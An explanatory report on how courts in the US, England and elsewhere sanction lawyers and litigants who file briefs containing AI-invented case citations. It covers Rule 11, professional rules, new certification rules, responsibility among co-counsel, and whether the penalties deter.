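Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most papers filed in civil cases in federal trial courts. A lawyer must sign each paper, or the party if they have no lawyer. Anyone who signs, files or later argues from the paper certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule does not mention citations, but judges reason that a lawyer can't have read a case that doesn't exist, and that filing a brief without reading the cases it cites is not a reasonable inquiry.

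In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, an order of June 8, 2026, Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi explained how courts apply this test. They ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done at the moment of signing, so a sincere belief that the cases were real is no defense. Being right about the law doesn't help either. When one lawyer stressed that she had attached her invented cases to correct statements of law, Aycock quoted an Alabama judge who had called a similar coincidence "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty for it. The Alabama judge reasoned that a lighter penalty would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of the law to rely on unchecked AI.

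Under Rule 11, an opponent who wants sanctions must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw the paper, although a judge who spots the problem can demand an explanation at once. The rule doesn't cover disputes over discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. Judges can then use their inherent power to punish abuse of the courts, but they must ordinarily find bad faith first. Aycock noted that courts across the country treat citing invented cases without checking them as equivalent to bad faith.

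The words "reasonable under the circumstances" also leave room for argument. In their note on the 1983 revision, the rule's drafters listed circumstances a judge might consider, including how much time the signer had and whether the signer had depended on another lawyer. In their 1993 note, they described the signer's responsibility to the court as "nondelegable". A lawyer who trusted a colleague can cite the 1983 note in defense, but the 1993 note makes that defense harder.

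### Competence, candor and supervision

Lawyers must also follow the profession's own rules, whether or not they signed the filing. Each state has its own version, usually modeled on the American Bar Association's rules. Lawyers must be competent, which includes preparing thoroughly. The rule on candor forbids them to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court and requires them to correct any they have made. A lawyer who cites an invented case believing it is real may therefore comply with the candor rule at first, but breaks it by failing to correct the filing after learning the truth. Under the rules on supervision, partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers and assistants behave properly.

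The ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The committee wrote that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, so a lawyer who uses AI to suggest ideas may need to check less than one who uses it to summarize contracts. For court filings, however, it said lawyers must review the citations and analysis in AI output and correct any errors before submitting it. The committee also told managers to set clear policies on AI and train their staff. The opinion is only advice, and state authorities discipline lawyers under their own rules.

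In June 2025, Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson ruled on two English cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. They held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work.

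In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases for a homeless man suing a London council. When the council's lawyers asked about them, the law centre that had hired the barrister dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each toward the council's wasted costs. Sharp and Johnson referred both the barrister and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

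### Rules written with AI in mind

American courts have disagreed about whether AI calls for new rules. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dropped a proposed AI rule in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough, according to InternetUA. The clerk of the Tenth Circuit in Denver agreed that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said his court kept receiving unchecked ones. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to adopt an AI rule on November 20, 2026.

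| Court | What the filer certifies | Which filings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trial courts (Rule 11) | Legal arguments rest on existing law, after a reasonable inquiry | Most civil papers | In force |
| Judge Nina Wang, federal court in Colorado | Whether anyone used generative AI and, if so, that a human reviewed the text and the citations are real | Every filing | Since December 1, 2025 |
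| Florida state courts | Legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | Every filing | Since June 15, 2026 |
| Texas state courts | The signer has verified that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Every filing | Proposed June 26, 2026 |
| Tenth Circuit | A human has verified all authorities and quotations | Filings prepared with AI | From January 2027 |

Small differences in a rule's wording affect how far a signer can rely on other people. In Florida, the signer certifies that there are "good grounds" for the document to the best of their knowledge, but certifies without that qualification that the authorities it cites exist. A signer who checks carefully and still misses an invented case has therefore made a false statement to the court. Judges may punish the signer but don't have to.

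Read literally, the Texas proposal would require the signer to verify the cases personally, so a partner could not rely on an associate to do it. But Wang's requirements, set out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025), accept a review by "the filer or another human". However, everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the certificate, so a junior lawyer can't leave the responsibility to the partner whose name is on the brief.

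The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) describes a "patchwork" of requirements developed by local courts and forbids lower courts to impose their own rules on disclosing AI or certifying accuracy. The statewide rule requires only that the authorities be real and accurately cited. This avoids arguments about what counts as using AI, which is increasingly hard to define now that search engines and word processors include it. But judges get no warning when a model wrote part of a brief.

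The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) takes a similar approach. According to an official comment, the rule is not meant for disputes about how to interpret a real case. Before striking a filing or dismissing a case, judges would have to try a milder penalty or explain why one would not work. The court expected the change to take effect on October 1, but the orders it listed up to September 22 include no final approval (Supreme Court of Texas, 2026).

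Connecticut's state judges now require filers to verify AI-generated evidence as well as citations, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The State Bar of California has proposed adding a duty to verify authorities to its candor rule, as Demir notes, but had not adopted the change by October 2026.

### Signing for a colleague or another firm

The best-known case about invented citations, *Mata v. Avianca*, was partly about a lawyer who signed somebody else's work. Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT to research a brief for a passenger suing an airline. Schwartz was not licensed to practice in the federal court in Manhattan, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed it. LoDuca looked for grammatical errors but read none of the cases it cited, at least six of which did not exist.

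When the airline's lawyers and the judge couldn't find the cases, the two men stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the men and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Castel based his finding of bad faith largely on what the men did after others questioned the cases. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem promptly.

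LoDuca knew who had done the research and worked in the same office as that person. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), the research passed between two firms. A lawyer at Ellis George used three AI products, CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, to prepare an outline, which he sent to lawyers at K&L Gates. They put the material into a brief without knowing that he had used AI. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

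Michael Wilner, a retired judge who was handling the discovery dispute, asked K&L Gates about two cases he couldn't find. The firm sent a new version of the brief without them, but it still contained at least six AI-generated errors. Wilner ordered K&L Gates and a second firm to pay $31,100 toward the costs of the dispute, threw out the briefs and refused the discovery they had asked for. He did not punish any individual lawyer.

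Wilner blamed both those who sent the outline and those who received it. He wrote that passing it on without disclosing its origin "realistically put those professionals in harm's way". A warning would have given the K&L Gates lawyers a reason to check, but they needed to check anyway, because an outline written by a person can also be wrong.

### Trusting the client's research

Lawyers often have to rely on clients for facts the clients witnessed, but in *Al-Haroun* a solicitor relied on his client for legal research. Hamad Al-Haroun, who was suing Qatar National Bank for about £89 million, had done the research himself using AI tools. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, put the results before the court without checking them. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist, and many of the others did not contain the quoted words or support the argument.

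Al-Haroun apologized and took responsibility, but Sharp and Johnson found it extraordinary that his lawyer, Hussain, had relied on him for legal research "rather than the other way around". They referred Hussain to the solicitors' regulator but decided against contempt proceedings because nothing showed that he had known the citations were false.

A lawyer in Virginia pasted a client's research and arguments into a filing without verifying them, according to Langham's *It is Certainly No Longer So* (2026).

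In the United States, Rule 11 bars judges from fining a client for legal arguments that have no basis in law if the client has a lawyer. But the client can still lose the case over the lawyer's mistakes. In February 2026, a New York judge decided to enter judgment against a company because its lawyer kept filing false citations, as reported in Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026).

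### Local lawyers who lend their names

American lawyers need a court's permission to appear outside the places where they are licensed. Many courts also require them to work with a local lawyer, known as local counsel. Some local counsel advise on every document, while others do little more than add their names.

*Withers v. City of Aberdeen* involved two such pairs, one on each side. Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing the Mississippi city over unpaid legal fees. Judge Aycock found six invented cases in three filings, four cited by the city's lawyers and two by Withers's. She had ordered the city's lawyers to personally pay the other side's legal fees for an earlier stage of the case, and three of the city's invented cases were in a filing that challenged those fees.

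| Lawyer | Role | What went wrong | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kathleen Wilson | Drafted for Withers | Used an AI drafting program and did not check the cases | $2,500 fine, two-year ban from the court, course on AI and ethics |
| Shauncey Ridgeway | Local counsel for Withers | Discussed drafts with Wilson but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |
| Kathryn Williams | Drafted for the city | Used AI research software and did not check the cases | $3,500 fine, two-year ban from the court |
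| Mark McClinton | Local counsel for the city | Let Williams add his signature to filings he had not seen | $1,000 fine, removal from the case |

Aycock also removed the two drafters from the case and referred all four lawyers for discipline. She held that the drafters bore more responsibility because they had acted in bad faith, while the local lawyers had been careless. Neither local lawyer had known that the drafter on their side was using AI, but neither offered that as an excuse, and both had reported themselves to the Mississippi bar. The court's rules make local counsel "responsible for the conduct of the proceeding", so Aycock could punish them for more than failing to read a brief.

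Withers and the city lost their lawyers and their March trial date. Aycock gave them until August 7 to find new lawyers, and warned Withers that she would dismiss his case unless he found a lawyer or told her he would represent himself.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient in a similar case. Three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

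Taking responsibility can't explain why he paid nothing, because Ridgeway and McClinton also took responsibility. The lack of time might explain it, since the 1983 note to Rule 11 lists time as something a judge can consider. But a local lawyer who gets a brief an hour before the deadline can still look up its cases, ask for an extension or refuse to sign. If getting a brief late always excused local lawyers, lead lawyers could protect them by sending every brief late.

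Both decisions hold that local counsel has a duty to check the sources, but they differ on the penalty. Another judge, Kearney (2026), wrote in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* that local lawyers in his Pennsylvania court swear to ensure that out-of-town counsel will fully comply with its rules. A lawyer who accepts a small fee to file another firm's papers may not realize how much that promise covers.

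### What opposing lawyers owe the court

Rule 11 does not require lawyers to check the other side's citations, but failing to do so cost one side money in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). A California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated. Her lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his writing and had not reread the brief before filing it. The court fined him $10,000 and sent its opinion to the State Bar. It declined to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not reported the false quotations and apparently learned of them only from the court.

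Courts award legal fees in such cases partly to repay the work of exposing false citations, and the defendants' lawyers had not done that work. Some people would still call the decision unfair, because the defendants had not invented anything and had to pay lawyers to answer a bad brief. But it gives opponents a reason to check citations without making them responsible for the false ones they miss.

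Opponents who check citations can find fabrications quickly. In the Delaware Court of Chancery case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the plaintiffs filed their brief on January 22, 2026, and the defendants identified invented citations and quotations in it five days later. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Can't Say They Didn't Warn You* advises lawyers to routinely check the authorities their opponents cite.

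Responsibility for checking sources is less clear when both sides file a document together. In *Disruptive Resources v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, the parties filed a joint brief on the meaning of a patent, and the plaintiff's lawyer disclosed that his use of AI had introduced multiple errors. Judge Choe-Groves ordered him, but not the defendants' lawyers, to explain why she should not impose sanctions. That seems sensible if each side wrote its own part, but it would be less so if the defendants' lawyers had agreed to his statement of the law.

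### What "cannot be delegated" leaves open

In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), Magistrate Judge Jason Robertson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma wrote that a lawyer's obligation under Rule 11 "cannot be outsourced to technology or delegated to co-counsel", a statement Aycock quoted. Lawyers routinely delegate research, but Robertson's point is that the signer still answers to the court if the person or program that did the work got it wrong.

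The signer may have to personally repeat a check that a competent colleague has already made. The California court in *Noland* required this, holding that the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation. Federal Rule 11 is less definite. A partner who asks a careful associate to open every case, and sees the printed copies, has made a better inquiry than LoDuca did. If the filing still cites one invented case, a judge could reasonably decide that the partner met the federal standard but broke the Texas or California one.

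Under the ABA's model rules, a partner who didn't sign a filing doesn't automatically answer for a subordinate's misconduct. The partner is responsible only if they ordered or approved it, knew about it in time to prevent the harm, or failed to supervise properly. In England, Sharp and Johnson went further, telling managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical steps against AI errors and warning that future hearings would examine whether they had. Junior lawyers are still responsible for a clear breach of the rules, even if they were following orders.

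The position of law firms has changed over time. In 1989, the Supreme Court held that judges could use Rule 11 to punish only the individual who signed, and not the firm, precisely because the duty was personal. The drafters reversed this in 1993. A firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Judges still have considerable discretion, especially when they use their inherent power:

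- In *Mata*, the judge punished the lawyers and their firm.
- In *Lacey*, Wilner punished the firms but no individual lawyers.
- In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the Alabama case about "pure luck", the judge punished three lawyers but spared their firm, Butler Snow, which had warned its staff about AI and responded seriously to the errors.

A firm's policy can therefore protect the firm while making things worse for the lawyer who ignores it. Williams's firm required its lawyers to verify AI output, and Aycock treated Williams's breach as evidence of bad faith. Wilson's one-person firm had no policy. She told the judge she hadn't known AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. Wilson filed more AI-generated errors in a Louisiana bankruptcy case two months after the hearing.

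In *Leiske*, the Delaware court asked for sworn statements from both the lawyer and the firm before deciding on sanctions, according to *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026). The statements may help the judge learn whether one person ignored the firm's checks or the firm had none.

Paralegals and secretaries seldom answer to the court themselves, because Rule 11 allows sanctions only against lawyers, law firms and parties. An employer can dismiss an assistant, but the lawyer has to explain the brief. This is harsh on a lawyer whose assistant secretly used a chatbot, but the same rule already applies when an assistant copies a case from an unreliable website.

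### Relying on a legal research tool

The makers of research tools are not on Rule 11's list either, so any claim against them would have to rest on a contract or some other law. Lawyers might still argue that trusting a specialist legal product was more reasonable than trusting a general chatbot. Opinion 512 gives this argument some support, because the amount of checking it calls for depends on the tool.

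Judges have given little weight to a lawyer's use of a legal research tool when the citations turned out to be false. In *Milton Robinson Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), a Connecticut lawyer used Descrybe.AI, a legal research tool, and filed several invented citations. The judge found that he had "abdicated his responsibilities under Rule 11". *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit* (Sawicki, 2025) reports that she fined him $500 and noted his remorse.

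Williams had also used legal research software. She told Aycock that it covered the places where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock asked why she had used it for a Mississippi case, Williams said it was supposed to give regional results. Aycock concluded that she had known about the limitation and ignored it. A tool that works well for Texas law can give convincing but false answers about another state's law, and the lawyer is better placed than the judge to know what the tool covers.

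Demir cites *Mercante v. Tarzia*, an October 2026 case, as an example of unchecked claims from Westlaw's AI tool. It raises the harder question of whether filers can rely on an established product. Lawyers have trusted Westlaw to supply real cases for decades, and if a citation links to a case in its database, the case probably exists. But the AI tool's summary of that case can be wrong, so the filer has to read the decision.

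Invented cases have even appeared in legal databases. Castel attached one to his *Mata* opinion, with a warning not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the case's full text and added links to the citations in it, according to UNC Law Library. Within a few days they had replaced the text with an image. They have also occasionally linked the citation of an invented case to the real case at the same volume and page, so a lawyer needs to check which case the link opens.

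### People who represent themselves

Rule 11 applies to self-represented litigants too, as do the new Florida, Connecticut and Tenth Circuit rules. Robertson makes this point in *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), his guidance for people who file in his court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma. The standard is still a reasonable inquiry under the circumstances, but judges consider legal training when they choose a sanction, so someone without it can expect more leniency than an experienced lawyer.

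Many courts start with a warning. In *Al-Hamim*, a Colorado appeals court did not punish a self-represented man but said it would not "look kindly on similar infractions in the future", according to Spencer Fane. In 2023, a British tax tribunal found that a taxpayer, Felicity Harber, had supplied nine invented cases. It accepted that she had not known they were invented and did not punish her.

According to Ropes & Gray, an American magistrate judge imposed no sanction on a plaintiff who admitted he knew little about legal research, but required a sworn declaration with any future AI-assisted filing. The plaintiff would have to name the tool, mark the passages it wrote and confirm that they were accurate. The declaration would show the court where to look for errors, but it wouldn't teach the plaintiff how to find them or give him a legal database.

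Courts tolerate only so much misuse of AI, and how much varies even within one court. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the Tenth Circuit rejected a woman's appeal in an employment case because she had missed a deadline, and added that it would also dismiss the appeal as a sanction for her misuse of AI. Less than four months later, the Tenth Circuit (2026) only warned another litigant, Biglow, about what appeared to be similar conduct. The sanction probably changed little for Moore, who would have lost anyway, but it could decide the outcome for someone with a good case.

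Self-represented litigants have no law license, so a court can't refer them to the bar. But a judge can fine them for baseless legal arguments, because Rule 11 shields only clients with lawyers from such fines. On June 14, 2023, before the *Mata* ruling drew wide attention to invented cases, a Maine court dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint against the mortgage company Fannie Mae and ordered the litigant to pay legal fees and costs, according to Charlotin.

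## What penalties have courts imposed, and do they deter?

American judges who found invented cases in briefs have done everything from issuing a warning to ending the lawsuit, and they have sometimes responded differently to rather similar mistakes.

| Penalty | Example | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | *Yue v. Reaction Labs*, Texas, January 20, 2026 | Warned a lawyer over one invented case and two misrepresented ones |
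| Training | *Xiong v. Becerra*, California, January 14, 2026 | Made a lawyer's staff read a transcript in which the errors were discussed |
| Fine | *Ramirez v. Humala*, New York, May 13, 2025 | $1,000 |
| Payment of the other side's costs | *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, Alabama, March 31, 2026 | More than $55,000 in legal fees |
| Removal from the case | *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, July 23, 2025 | Removed three lawyers |
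| Disciplinary referral | *Kaufman v. Upton*, Massachusetts, January 21, 2026 | Reported a lawyer to the bar |
| Loss of the case | *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, New York, February 5, 2026 | Entered judgment against the lawyer's client |

Charlotin lists no other penalty alongside the warning, the training order or the referral, but judges often combine several. A referral is hard to rank against other penalties because it carries no immediate penalty itself, but the licensing body can end the lawyer's career.

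### The usual penalty

Most penalties are mild. In late January 2026, the 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's database were dated January 9 to 23. Of these, 21 ended in a warning and nine listed no outcome. Three imposed a fine (6%), and two others ordered the party at fault to pay costs. The database listed amounts for only three of these five payments, which were $7,000, $500 and 3,000 Israeli shekels (a little under $1,000). Three amounts are too few to show what is typical. In four other cases, the court had only ordered an explanation, so a penalty may have followed later.

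Lawyers fared worse than people without one. Sixteen of the 28 self-represented litigants got a warning, compared with five of the 22 lawyers.

Five-figure penalties mostly consist of legal fees. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes four federal cases from the first quarter of 2026 in which judges awarded a total of more than $225,000 in fees. In one of them, *Heimkes*, a lawyer had filed several documents with fabricated citations, and the judge ordered him to pay for the time his opponents had spent on them. The judge also recommended that the Alabama State Bar find him incompetent to practice law.

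A fee award depends on how many hours the other side's lawyers worked and what they charge, so it is a poor measure of how badly someone behaved. Fines are usually much smaller than fee awards. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a federal appeals court imposed one of the larger fines, $15,000 on each of the lawyers. They also had to pay more than $30,000 in fees and twice the other side's court costs.

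### Why an Alabama judge rejected fines

Judge Anna Manasco argued for harsher penalties in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow were defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a lawsuit by a prisoner. Two of their motions contained five false citations. One of the three, a partner, had got the citations from ChatGPT and added them to a colleague's drafts. Neither that colleague, who filed the motions, nor the head of their group checked the citations.

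In the *Sanctions Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, Judge Manasco reviewed earlier cases and found that most fines were between $500 and $5,000. If fines and public embarrassment worked, she reasoned, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She also thought a modest fine ignored the danger false citations pose to the courts and had little effect on a lawyer whose client kept him on anyway.

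Manasco removed the three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the bar. They also had to send her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judge in each of their pending cases. For a lawyer with many cases, that may be worse than a $5,000 fine.

The judge did not suspend the lawyers. Their firm, Butler Snow, had paid for an outside investigation of the filings they had made in Alabama's federal courts since April 2023, and the results reassured her that other cases were not at risk.

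The same federal district imposed a harsher penalty on a lawyer in March 2026. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, the court suspended him from practicing there for three months, removed him and his firm from the case, and made them pay more than $47,000 in fees, according to UIC Law Library. An excerpt on The Volokh Conspiracy shows that they also had to send out the order, much as the Butler Snow lawyers did.

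### What makes a penalty heavier or lighter

Bad faith affects what a judge may do as well as how severe the judge wants to be. The Butler Snow motions concerned discovery, which Rule 11 doesn't cover, so Manasco could punish the lawyers only for conduct at least equivalent to bad faith. She found that the partner's conduct met that standard because he knew the risk and verified none of the citations, even though his firm's policy required him to check them.

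In *Gharavi v. Google*, by contrast, a California judge imposed no penalty. According to Charlotin, a declaration had cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case, but the judge attributed the error to reliance on Bloomberg Law, which had reported the citation, and found neither recklessness nor bad faith.

Lawyers who explain fabricated citations badly tend to make their situation worse. In July 2026, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama dealt with a lawyer accused of citing two nonexistent opinions and at least five nonexistent quotations. He withdrew the passages and said he had not acted in bad faith. But when the judges asked where the material came from, he said only that it had not come from "a verified review of the cited opinions". The judges wrote that his lack of candor disappointed them, awarded fees to the other side and referred him to the court's committee on lawyers'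 conduct, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026).

In August 2026, a Florida state appeals court fined a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations and referred him to the bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

Candor doesn't guarantee a light penalty, though. Within three days of Manasco's first order, the Butler Snow lawyers admitted what had happened, but she still removed them from the case. Their remorse was one reason she didn't impose a harsher penalty.

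Judges disagree about whether to count the damage a lawyer has already suffered. Butler Snow asked Manasco to consider the bad publicity, but she refused, writing that courts don't rely on the media to discipline lawyers. In North Carolina, federal magistrate judge Robert Numbers publicly reprimanded a prosecutor who had deliberately filed a brief containing false material, but did not fine him because the prosecutor had already lost his job and was under investigation, according to *More Than a Fine*, an article by the law firm Klemchuk.

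Harm to the client can make a penalty harsher or lighter. A judge may be angrier when a client had a lot at stake. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. But removing a lawyer can hurt the client, who then has to find another and pay them to learn the case. Manasco considered this and found no hardship because the state attorney general had other lawyers ready.

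Repeating the offense probably raises a penalty more than any other factor. A bankruptcy judge reprimanded one lawyer and called her use of AI "particularly egregious" because the other parties and the court had repeatedly pointed out the flaws in her filings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*. A New York lawyer who kept submitting flawed filings after similar warnings lost his client's case.

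### How a company lost its case

Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many businesses that the toy company Flycatcher had sued over its trademarks. In June 2025 he filed a brief in which 14 of about 60 cited cases did not exist. A lawyer for another defendant noticed and gave Feldman a day to withdraw the brief before telling the judge, but Feldman instead asked that lawyer to check his next draft.

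According to Judge Katherine Polk Failla's *Opinion and Order*, she then ordered Feldman to explain himself. He replied with a letter in which he invoked ancient Assyrian scribes, quoted *Fahrenheit 451*, and attributed to the *Mata* ruling a sentence that came from an article about it. In August, while waiting for a hearing, he filed another brief that cited another nonexistent case. Failla concluded that he had used AI for all three documents and had given her few true answers about it.

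Judges in her court weigh five questions before ending a case as a punishment:

- whether the person acted in bad faith
- how much the misconduct harmed the other side
- whether it was a pattern or a single lapse
- whether and when the person corrected it
- whether it is likely to happen again

Failla answered all of these questions against Feldman. For bad faith, it was enough that he knew his methods were likely to produce false citations and avoided finding out whether they had. She did not need proof that he knew each case was fake. She entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defense, and left the damages to be decided later.

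In October 2026, the judge ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, noting that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

### Losing a license, or going to prison

A court can bar a lawyer from its own courtroom, but usually only a licensing body, or the court that oversees it, can take away the right to practice law. Judges refer many lawyers for discipline, but much less is known about the outcomes because these proceedings are slow and often confidential until they end.

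In an early case, a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended the lawyer Zachariah Crabill in November 2023 for a year and a day. He had to serve 90 days, and the rest would be set aside if he completed probation. Crabill had discovered before a hearing that ChatGPT had invented cases in his motion, but he did not tell the court, and he blamed an intern when its judge raised the problem. In Australia, Victoria's legal regulator restricted a solicitor's license in August 2025 after he gave a family court a list of nonexistent cases. He could no longer run his own practice or handle clients' money, and had to work under supervision for two years. Both lawyers could keep practicing in some form, but the restrictions were much heavier penalties than a typical fine.

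On November 17, 2026, the US Justice Department's ethics watchdog, the Office of Professional Responsibility, released anonymized findings about two of the department's lawyers. According to Bloomberg Law's account, relayed in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), only one of them had filed invented material. This lawyer used AI to draft a court filing that contained false quotations, then misled the court about it. The office found that the lawyer had acted "knowingly and intentionally". The other had uploaded protected documents to a public AI program, which the office called reckless.

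Neither Justice Department lawyer has yet faced a state bar over these findings. The office sent both cases to another unit in the department, which can recommend action to the state bars, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026). Bloomberg Law noted that the more serious case matches that of Rudy Renfer, the North Carolina prosecutor whom Judge Numbers reprimanded in May. Renfer's office fired him in March after 17 years there, according to Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors*.

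Lawyers in England can face harsher penalties, at least in theory. In their 2025 ruling on *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson warned that putting false material before a court can be contempt, depending on what the lawyer knew. Contempt carries up to two years in prison. Doing it intending to interfere with justice is a separate crime, perverting the course of justice, with a maximum sentence of life.

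The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* did not meet the threshold for contempt proceedings, because nothing showed that he knew the citations were false. The barrister in *Ayinde* did, because the judges thought she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. They still decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior, already faced her regulator and may have been poorly supervised. English judges can therefore decline to begin proceedings even when the threshold is met.

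### Do penalties deter?

Manasco inferred from the number of cases that fines were not working. When she ruled in July 2025, Charlotin's database held 234 cases worldwide, according to *When AI Policies Fail* (2025), an article from the legal technology group EDRM. By late November 2026 it held ten times as many. By her reasoning, this increase would also show that removing lawyers from cases does not work, since judges did that more often over the same period.

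The number of known cases doesn't show whether penalties deter false citations. More lawyers and litigants used AI each year, and more opponents and judges knew what to look for. Either change would raise the number of known cases even if penalties were preventing many others. Heavy penalties may have contributed to the apparent fall in new cases during 2026, but better AI tools would have reduced false citations whatever judges did.

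Supporters of harsher penalties have a reasonable argument that does not depend on counting cases. Checking a brief takes hours that a lawyer may not be able to bill, so risking a $1,000 fine is cheaper. Manasco wanted a penalty large enough to make unchecked use of AI "unprofitable".

EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?*, by contrast, argues that penalties should be proportionate, consistent with how courts have treated similar errors, and leave lawyers free to use AI responsibly. *Johnson* involved five bad citations in two motions about evidence, and the lawyers could have argued the same points with real cases. Very heavy penalties might also tempt lawyers to hide how an error happened, although most of those caught doing so have fared badly.

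A larger penalty also deters only people who think about it when they file. Some lawyers have told judges they didn't know that AI could invent cases. News of any penalty, whatever its size, might teach them. Others know the risk and skip the check to save time. For them, the chance of getting caught probably matters more than the size of the fine. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached that conclusion about crime in a 2013 review of the research, and it seems likely to apply here too. Feldman cited another fake case even though a judge was reading his every citation and threatening him with sanctions, but few lawyers behave like him.

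One rough test is to compare lawyers with people who represent themselves. Better models help both groups, but only lawyers face bar referrals and removal. If those penalties deterred strongly, the lawyers' share of cases should have dropped. Lawyers accounted for 42% of the US entries in October 2025, by Pfefferkorn's figures, and about 40% a year later, by Vaquill's, including about 39% of the entries added in between. This small decline is weak evidence against a large effect, partly because the two groups may have taken up AI at different speeds, and partly because some of the newer entries concern briefs filed before the harshest rulings.

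A much better test would use the filings themselves. Researchers could take a random sample of briefs filed in one court before and after a severe, well-publicized ruling, run the same citation check on all of them, and repeat the process for a court that had issued only warnings. If false citations fell faster in the first court, deterrence would be the most likely explanation. Researchers would also need to know how many of the briefs involved AI, perhaps by choosing courts that make filers disclose it. Such a study is feasible because most American court filings are public, but nobody seems to have published one.

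### Should a client lose a case over the lawyer's citations?

Failla relied on a 1962 Supreme Court decision, *Link v. Wabash Railroad*, which held that a client is bound by what their lawyer does. In *Link*, a man lost his lawsuit because his lawyer missed a conference with the judge. The Court reasoned that the client chose the lawyer, and the other side should not bear the consequences of a bad choice. In Failla's case, Flycatcher had spent months dealing with briefs that should not have been filed.

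Clients can seldom tell whether a brief cites real cases, which is one reason they hire lawyers. Judge Manasco declined to punish the former prisons commissioner because he had known nothing about the false citations. An Oregon judge was harsher in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in March 2026. According to UIC Law Library, the judge permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims over fabricated authorities and other rule violations, and ordered two lawyers to pay a combined total of more than $94,000 in fees.

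A client who loses this way can presumably sue the lawyer for malpractice (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client*, 2026). That remedy is slow and uncertain because the client generally has to prove that a competent lawyer would have got a better result, then collect the money. Feldman's reluctance to pay $39,000 suggests that collecting a larger sum could be difficult.

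In *LeTennier*, the foreclosure appeal with 23 invented cases, a New York appeals court fined the lawyer, but not the client, $5,000 for the false citations. It also fined them $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal, and the client had filed several motions himself, according to NYSBA.

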